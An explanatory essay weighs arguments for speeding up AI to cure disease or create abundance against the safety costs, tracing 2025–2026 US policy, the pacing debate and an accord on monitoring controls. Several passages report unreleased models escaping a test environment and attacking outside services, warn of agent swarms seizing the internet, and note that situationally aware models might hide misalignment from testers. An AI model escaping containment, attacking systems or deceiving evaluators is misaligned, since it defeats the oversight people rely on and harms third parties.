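# Peace, abundance and other social goals as reasons to speed up AI, and what speed costs in safety

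## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some heads of AI companies, public officials and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should arrive quickly because it would cure disease, end poverty, secure peace or protect humanity from other dangers. The evidence differs a good deal from goal to goal, but the reasoning is much the same: AI would achieve the goal, and people suffer while they wait for it, so delay does harm. Critics seldom dispute the goals, but they object that haste leaves less time to make AI systems safe, and that a bad enough failure would make the goals unattainable and destroy much else.

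Most of the argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* defines it similarly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the full range of mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed the best human experts in nearly every field. A narrow AI system is built for one task, such as predicting protein shapes or storm paths.

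### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The goal is very valuable.
2. Advanced AI would achieve it.
3. Faster development would bring it sooner.
4. The gain from having it sooner exceeds the risk that the extra speed adds.
5. So development should speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a shorter version of the argument in *Against racing to AGI*, before opposing it. Aligned AGI, put to good use, would greatly improve human welfare, and all else being equal, people are better off getting those benefits earlier. There is therefore a reason to speed up. Few would dispute this, but "all else being equal" sets the risk aside, so other reasons might outweigh this one. Recommending speed also requires comparing the gain with the risk, and most of the disagreement is about that comparison.

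Some of the steps are factual and some are moral. Calling a goal very valuable is a moral judgement, though hardly anyone contests it for something like ending poverty. Whether advanced AI would achieve the goal and whether faster development would bring it sooner are questions of fact. Faster development would not necessarily bring an earlier result, since a new drug still has to go through trials and a fast start can provoke opposition. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) warns that disruption from AI could lead to a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

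Weighing the gain against the risk involves both a question of fact and a value judgment. How much danger a faster schedule adds is a factual question, though a very hard one. How many years of earlier cures would justify a given chance of human extinction is a value judgment that no measurement could settle. Drug regulators face a milder form of the problem. In *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, Mahlich, Riou and Verry (2023) discuss 44 applications submitted to both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart, all based on trials without a comparison group. The FDA rejected one of them and the European agency rejected nine. Mahlich and colleagues conclude that accepting the remaining uncertainty is purely a matter of preference. That probably goes too far, since two agencies can also interpret the same data differently, but it is hard to believe that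 attitudes to risk played no part.

A favourable comparison justifies speeding up AI only if it is acceptable to take a gamble with good odds on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this assumption in *Full speed ahead!* He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he objects to calculations that leave out future generations.

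*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges what it calls the instrumental case for AGI, the claim that AGI will solve pressing problems and improve human welfare. It uses evidence from evolution to dispute a factual premise of that case, that general intelligence is obviously valuable. If the evidence is good, it weakens the case for AGI but does not make the goals any less worth having.

### Three claims that advocates often run together

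Advocates of speeding up AI often switch between three claims as if they were the same: that AI would help achieve a social goal, that only general and very capable AI would do so, and that this AI must come soon.

The claim that AI would help is the easiest to support, and much of the support comes from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Such successes are a good reason to build more narrow systems and get them into laboratories, but a much weaker reason to hurry towards AGI. IFP points out that companies could move staff and computing power from the riskiest frontier research to applied systems like AlphaFold, or to spreading existing AI, without necessarily slowing innovation as a whole. So a person can consistently believe that AI is the best hope for medicine and still want the frontier to advance more slowly.

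Advocates don't need the literal claim that only very capable general AI would do. It would be enough if general AI reached the goal so much earlier, or so much more fully, than narrow AI and ordinary research that the difference was worth the risk. Even this weaker claim requires comparing rapid AGI with whatever else people would be doing about the problem. US drug law requires a similar comparison. In deciding whether to approve a drug early, the FDA must take into account "the availability or lack of alternative treatments". Patients seem to consider alternatives too. Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, interviewed 30 people with breast cancer, who were most willing to accept an unproven drug when they had no other option or when the expected benefit was transformative. They saw much less reason to rush when a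 working treatment already existed.

The value of a goal, however large, does not show that AI must come soon. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) distinguish wanting humanity to get the benefits of progress eventually from wanting it to get them soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of them. They write that the weight each deserves depends on one's values. Someone with a dying parent needs a cure soon, while someone who cares only that it eventually arrives can wait. Urgency therefore needs its own argument, usually a deadline of some sort: people are dying now, another danger is approaching, or a rival will get there first.

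### The terms, using a drug regulator as the example

Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve a new cancer drug. Early results show that the drug shrinks tumours, which often but not always means that patients will live longer. The regulator can approve the drug now or wait for longer trials to show whether they do.

Under the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Program*, the agency can approve a drug before trials have confirmed that it benefits patients. It bases the approval on a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as a scan or laboratory measurement that should predict a benefit to the patient but is not itself one. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The programme grew out of the HIV/AIDS epidemic. According to the National Academies, the FDA approved the drug AZT on a surrogate endpoint in 1987 because the need was urgent and treatments were lacking.

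A regulator who approves a drug early may give patients something that doesn't work. Forrest and colleagues count eight accelerated approvals for breast cancer over two decades, two of which were withdrawn because no benefit was confirmed. Waiting, however, may keep a good drug from people who die in the meantime. The *cost of delay* is the deaths, poverty and other harms that occur during such a wait. The standard example, retold in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a US law that made companies prove that a drug worked before selling it. Peltzman found no measurable gain in safety and a dramatic slowdown in new treatments. One law from the 1960s cannot show what waiting usually achieves, but it is a reason not to assume that delay is the safe choice.

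*Acceleration* is any choice that brings more capable AI sooner, whether through more investment, fewer rules or earlier release. The regulator accelerates by approving a drug on evidence that it shrinks tumours. The word also has an ideological sense. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes effective accelerationism as a current of thought, popular in Silicon Valley, that promotes fast, unconstrained technology as the way to solve global problems. A person can favour a particular acceleration without accepting any of that ideology.

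*Development* is building a more capable system, and *deployment* is putting it to use in the world. Nearly all of a drug's danger to the public comes with deployment, so approval is a sensible place for a checkpoint, but an AI system can also do harm while it is still being developed. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that governed only release would not have covered those models. Slowing development and delaying deployment are therefore different policies, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats them as separate ways of gaining time for safety work.

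*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend and value. Good behaviour in a test is something like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Häggström points to growing evidence that present AI systems are beginning to show awareness of their own situation. Unlike a drug, a misaligned system with enough of that awareness might hide its misalignment from the people testing it.

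*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The comparison with medicine largely fails for this kind of risk. A bad drug harms only the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it, although the National Academies record concern that this happens slowly. Extinction cannot be undone, and everyone is exposed to the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the danger.

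A *pause* is a halt to frontier development or deployment, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. *Pacing* is deliberately slowing frontier progress without halting it. For example, a regulator who suspends a drug trial is imposing a pause, while one who requires a small trial before a large one is pacing. Other writers use the words more loosely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses pacing to mean any control over when developers reach a given level of capability, and counts a temporary pause as one of four ways to do it. IFP calls the term vague. Having the means to slow down is also different from slowing down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls developing those means "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having them is especially strong, and that the harder questions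 start with how to use them in practice.

### The trade-off as an inequality

The comparison at the heart of the argument fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that AI succeeds on the faster schedule, meaning that the systems are aligned and deliver the goal. Let *B* be the value of having the goal earlier, Δ the chance of catastrophe that the extra speed adds, and *L* everything that a catastrophe would destroy. If expected value is the right guide, speeding up is worthwhile when

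*p* × *B* > Δ × *L*

This follows from comparing the expected values of the two schedules. A good future is worth *V* on the slow schedule and *V* + *B* on the fast one, and a catastrophe counts as zero. The fast schedule succeeds with chance *p* and the slow one with chance *p* + Δ, so their expected values are *p*(*V* + *B*) and (*p* + Δ)*V*. The difference is *pB* − Δ*V*, so *L* is *V*, the whole value of the good future, including the goal. If a catastrophe would be worse than nothing, *L* is larger. This calculation ignores middling outcomes, which a fuller model would have to include.

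*B*, on the left-hand side, is the value of having a cure earlier, which is usually much less than the value of having it at all. An advocate can easily overstate *B* by weighing the full value of ending cancer against the risk. The slow schedule would also deliver that cure, and a catastrophe would take it away.

For people who would die during the wait, though, the two values are the same, and the moral part of the comparison matters most here. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist in any case, so those deaths weigh heavily and *L* includes only the lives of such people. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on present choices, so *L* includes all the generations that would otherwise have followed, and a few years' delay looks small by comparison. Bostrom, who has published the fullest recent case for moving fairly fast, adopts the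 person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

How much risk is acceptable can depend heavily on the size of the losses, as cancer drugs show. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* contrasts the usual statistical threshold for approval, a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, with the roughly 24 to 28% that weighing the losses would recommend for pancreatic cancer. The second threshold is higher because a dying patient loses comparatively little by trying a useless drug. Bostrom in effect puts everyone now alive in that patient's position, since ageing and disease will kill them anyway. Those who take the impersonal view reply that humanity as a whole is not in that position.

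Δ may be small, and it may not even be positive. Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time at every stage of development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the contrary argument that alignment research needs more capable systems to study, so slowing frontier development would slow the research too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) observes that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. If delay didn't improve safety at all, Δ would be zero and any gain from speed would be enough to justify speeding up.

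The choice can also be about how long to delay. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), defines a "hurdle" as the reduction in danger that would make an AI company accept one more month of delay. The company then faces the same question for the month after. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

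Misalignment affects both sides of the inequality. Each of the goals depends on systems that do what people intend, so if haste makes alignment less likely, it raises the added danger Δ and lowers the chance of success *p*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that anyone who wants the growth and abundance needs "to avoid the risks involved". Failures well short of catastrophe, such as an AI system producing plausible but wrong medical research, would also lower *p*. An estimate of the benefits that assumes aligned systems is therefore too high until one multiplies it by the chance of getting such systems on the faster schedule.

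## Who has used these goals to argue for speed, and what they asked for

### Manifestos and company essays

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was a form of murder. The manifesto lists no measures, but Andreessen had proposed some that June in another essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He wanted companies of every size to be allowed to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could, and open-source AI to spread freely. He also wanted governments to reject rules that would shield large companies from competition, because he suspected those companies of using talk of danger to keep rivals out.

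Andreessen named two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism among the manifesto's "patron saints". The movement began online in 2022, and its founders valued the growth of intelligence and energy use for its own sake. Unlike Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder, that reason for speed doesn't depend on AI producing cures.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has emphasized abundance. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) he predicted that AI would create enough wealth to pay every American adult a yearly dividend, funded by taxes on large companies and land. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024) he added repairing the climate and discovering all of physics to the benefits he expected, and asked for much more energy and many more computer chips. He warned that without them, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over and that served mostly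 the rich. But he had also written, in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023), that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a more detailed account of the benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) covers his hopes for biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and for the most part it does not argue for reaching that point sooner. Amodei preferred to talk about risks because he thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. He also worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like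 propaganda for its own financial interests. In medicine, he complained about delays caused by the bureaucracy of clinical trials. He asked for speed in AI itself only when discussing peace, where he proposed that democracies gain a lead over authoritarian states by scaling up quickly and denying those states advanced chips.

### The US government's programme

Vice President JD Vance brought the argument into US policy with a speech at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he predicted revolutionary applications in economic innovation, job creation, national security, health care and free expression. He said that restricting development now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the market and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

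Vance asked mainly for lighter rules. He promised "pro-growth policies" at home and urged other countries to adopt rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and complained about the cost to small firms of complying with European data-protection law. He also asked for construction. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI would be won "by building", from reliable power plants to chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a much-needed change of direction that matched the Chamber's own goals for growth.

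The White House turned these themes into recommendations in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan promised Americans prosperity, security and a new age of human flourishing, but it gave its objective as achieving "the President's vision of global AI dominance". To that end it recommended most of the measures that advocates of speed had wanted:

- **Lighter rules:** federal agencies should find and repeal regulations that hinder AI.
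- **Limits on state laws:** agencies should consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding, and hold money back where those laws would get in the way.
- **Data-centre permits:** builders should get exemptions from some environmental reviews and access to federal land.
- **Public money:** the government should invest in automated laboratories and scientific datasets.

The plan also recommended research into how AI models work and how to control them, federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It was evidently written in the belief that the country could have both more speed and more safety.

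Trump signed an order to speed up data-centre permits on the day the plan came out. Limits on state AI laws were harder to get. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again with a proposal to override state laws without creating a new regulator. As of July 2026, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed that proposal as not enacted.

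Industry pushback may have shortened the government's planned review of new frontier models in 2026. A draft executive order that Politico published on 22 May gave officials 90 days with a model before its release, and the order Trump eventually signed gives them 30. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by the marketing news site PPC Land, says Trump put off signing the longer version after pushback from industry. McDonogh names David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser and had co-signed the Action Plan. If that pushback shortened the review, it allows companies to release each model up to 60 days earlier. Even so, by mid-2026 even this administration had accepted some delay before release.

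### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, asked for the means to slow down AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July 2026 and later 1,171. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. They shared the hopes of those arguing for speed, writing that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". But their employers believed they were close to automating AI research, and progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development.

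The signers asked for brakes, in Carlsmith's sense, without saying when to use them. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it committed them to nothing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

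Amodei went further on 12 September. He had already warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI in a 38-page essay in January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He kept his earlier hopes for AI, and the new essay opens with cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, faster growth, abundance and a renaissance of democracy. It also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He had changed his mind about the pace for two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI systems had been doing so much of the work of building their successors that progress had sped up drastically. He also feared that more capable models would repeat the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked outside companies. He wrote that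 a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting global coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wanted the government's help with the common limits, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law.

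Leaders of the other top AI companies responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Berkowitz wondered whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

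They differed on the means. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the main executives' positions a few days later. OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and still supported state legislation, which put it at odds with the White House on both. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Musk doubted that officials could judge a new model and preferred to let competitors examine it for a week or two. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to letting a handful of companies control it.

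Two prominent executives opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could set its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, saw no need for new laws or regulations because market forces already served that purpose. Both men wanted each company to keep deciding for itself, which in a race has much the same effect as asking for more speed, though neither asked for that.

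### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for days earlier. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as answering that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a conspiracy against AI and data centres was pleasing China. *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI would bring "more good than bad". But his reason for refusing a slowdown was the race, and he hardly mentioned cures or growth.

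Congress was less united. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action "so that we can slow down". Vance accepted that AI carried risks but found it "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Altman replied, in effect, that they could, and that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need a law or an antitrust exemption to begin.

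On 29 September Trump gathered the companies at the White House, where he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers that name for AI, and ordered federal agencies the same day to use it.) The signers were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports from the text, each company made four commitments:

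1. It will run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed.
3. It will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
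4. It will name an independent committee of its board to receive reports from these teams and auditors and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force and, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signers agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and conceded that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

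None of the four commitments concerns speed. A company could keep all of them and train its next model as fast as before, unless an auditor found something serious and the board chose to act on it. The text opens by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which was Zuckerberg's position two weeks earlier. Amodei got outside evaluators, but no promise that they would have desks inside the companies, and he got no common limits. Both men nonetheless described the result as a start, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) for Amodei and The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) for Zuckerberg. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done.

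The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is softer about the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

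The accord also does not define what counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, for example if one of them hired the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap.

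### Whether the goals explain the conduct

People who mean what they say about a goal should ask for the measures that would serve it best and be willing to give something up for it.

The US government's policy looks much more like a plan to stay ahead of other countries than a plan to cure disease. Lighter rules, more power plants and more chip factories all serve that aim, the Action Plan states it openly, and Trump cited it when he refused to slow down. Vance mentioned health care among the benefits, but none of the four points he announced in Paris dealt with it. The obstacles that Amodei had described in medicine were slow experiments, scarce data and clinical trials, and a data-centre permit removes none of them. The Action Plan's automated laboratories and datasets address them more directly, but they are a small part of the plan. The administration may well believe that whatever advances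 AI will eventually help patients, but it probably would not have changed its policy if it had learned that AI would cure diseases more slowly than people hope.

The companies' motives are harder to judge, because many of their actions fit both high ideals and a wish for profit. A company has to raise billions to build frontier AI, whether it wants to cure cancer or only to get rich. On the day of the accord, Basu recounts, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. During the presentation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both companies,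 resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither was acting responsibly.

Sacrifices would be better evidence, but so far they are modest. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is presumably a sacrifice for the company, though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's embedded evaluators will see things that most companies would rather keep private, but they need not slow training. Neither step is the slowdown in frontier development that Sacks had asked for.

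His dare is not a reliable test of sincerity, though. The employees had already explained in their letter why a company that sincerely wanted a slower pace might not slow down alone: its rivals would continue, and the world would be little safer. A company that was only pretending would give the same excuse. That excuse is weaker for OpenAI than for others, because Altman had said publicly that the work could begin without a law. Better evidence would be a company supporting a rule that bound it at least as tightly as its competitors, and then following it when a profitable release was at stake.

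### The dispute over motives

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry. Sacks said that unless the companies paced themselves voluntarily, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Vance made a similar point when he compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

People who want more regulation also make this charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would require Anthropic's rivals to do the testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks that Amodei believes what he says. But Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects that much money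 to weaken good intentions. He doubts the embedded evaluators for the same reason. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government backs them, whereas evaluators who work inside Anthropic for a fraction of its salaries will eventually apply for jobs there.

Sacks and Karpf both suspect that AI companies would misuse regulation, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sacks would leave the companies to restrain themselves, while Karpf would have public agencies write and enforce the rules without letting the industry design them. If the worry is regulatory capture, Karpf's remedy fits it better, because companies with an interest in misusing rules also have an interest in cutting corners when there are none.

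Amodei writes that Anthropic has called for well-considered regulation for years, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". That consistency is some evidence of sincerity, but Karpf's complaint is that Anthropic has consistently wanted rules that suit it. Its competitors' reaction is stronger evidence. Musk and Altman had no reason to hand Anthropic an advantage, yet both endorsed the essay, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. That makes a scheme to favour one company unlikely. The plan could still be a scheme to favour all the leaders over newcomers, which would need an antitrust waiver. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is an equally good reason for an honest or a cynical company to want it.

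The opponents of pacing have money at stake as well. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race, Meta would have to slow down with everyone else, and Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology. They reply that the profit motive also encourages safety. Huang argues that customers will not buy what they do not trust, and Zuckerberg says that companies face "significant liability" for harm. These incentives work tolerably well for a faulty product whose victims can sue, but badly for a disaster larger than the company could pay for, and not at all if no courts survive. Vance argued in his Paris speech that restrictions favour companies already in the market, so lighter rules protect students and start-ups. This is a fair point about costly paperwork, but few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and a rule could exempt those that cannot.

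The last accusation concerns the congressional elections of November 2026. Amodei's essay appeared 52 days before the vote, and Sacks suggested that it might be "an election-season psyop" (psychological manipulation). Berkowitz reports that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. But Amodei had published his long warning in January and the employees had published their letter in July, and the attacks by OpenAI's models, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons, were not timed to the election. Trump also had an election to consider when he described opposition to data centres as a conspiracy.

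Both camps had also put money into politics well before September 2026. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman's backing makes the division into two camps less clear, because by September his company was calling for mandatory safety rules.

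## Curing disease and extending life

The argument for speed is most urgent in medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, and if advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, each day of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Accelerationists sometimes speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, describes this idea in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* and understands its appeal. He says that if AI really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die", but he questions whether it can.

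### Why delay would cost lives

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper took the argument seriously, although they wanted AI to slow down. They were responding to a Twitter user who had asked what a moratorium on AI would mean for people with a terminal illness. They pointed out that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all deaths, and that five million families a year bury a child under five. They argued that AI able to do everything human scientists do would replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

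Having a thousand times as many researchers would not make research a thousand times faster, because they would soon be waiting for the same laboratory animals and patients. But even if trials delayed a cure until a decade after the AI arrived, it would still come far earlier than 2200.

Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, but the risk adds up. An operation could kill the patient at once or add many years of life. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient might die first. Bostrom also reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

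### How much safety a year's delay would have to buy

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *r*, the two sides balance when

*r* × 8.2 billion = 62 million

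which makes *r* about 0.76 percentage points. A delay that buys more safety than this saves lives on average, and one that buys less costs lives.

By this count, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should wait, because the year would lower the risk by one percentage point. If they put the risk at 5%, a tenth is only half a point, and they should go ahead. Strictly, the threshold is a little lower than 0.76 percentage points, because the people who die during the wait would have survived on the fast schedule only if that schedule had succeeded. If its chance of success were 80%, the threshold would be about 0.61 points.

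Nobody should expect all deaths to stop at once, so it is worth repeating the sum with weaker assumptions.

| What AI would do | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths on arrival | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Prevent half of deaths on arrival | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Prevent half of deaths after a ten-year rollout, all of it a year later | 31 million | 0.38 points |
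| The same, but with the rollout only six months later | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |
| Prevent 95% of cancer deaths and no others | 9.5 million | 0.12 points |

A gradual rollout does not reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. Suppose the share of deaths that AI prevents rises evenly from zero to a half over ten years. A year's delay moves this whole schedule back by a year. In most years of the rollout, about 3.1 million more people then die than on the fast schedule, and over eleven years the extra deaths add up to the same 31 million. So pointing out that hospitals and regulators are slow is not enough to defeat the argument for speed.

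Delay does less harm if people use the time to prepare. If laboratories, regulators and health services prepared so well during the extra year that treatments reached patients only six months late, the harm would halve. Ordinary medical progress during the wait would reduce it further. The cancer row, which uses Harris's figure of almost 10 million deaths a year, shows how much the argument depends on AI doing more than curing one group of diseases.

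A count of lives also gives a child and a 90-year-old the same weight and leaves out how long patients live after a cure. If AI cured some diseases but not ageing, many of the people it saved would die of something else a few years later, whereas extinction would take decades from most people. Models that count years of life can correct for this. The count of lives also excludes pain and disability, so it understates what medicine could do. It excludes future generations too, which is the most important omission on the impersonal view.

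### Amodei's case for a century of progress in a decade

How many deaths AI could prevent, and how soon, depends on how much it would speed up biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods, designing experiments and directing people or laboratory robots to carry them out. He thinks biologists who doubt AI's value usually imagine a tool for analysing data, which would be limited by the data.

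In his account, roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could speed them up at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searching. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

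He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some discoveries build on earlier ones and experiments take time. Cells grow at their own pace, animal studies can take months and human studies often take years.

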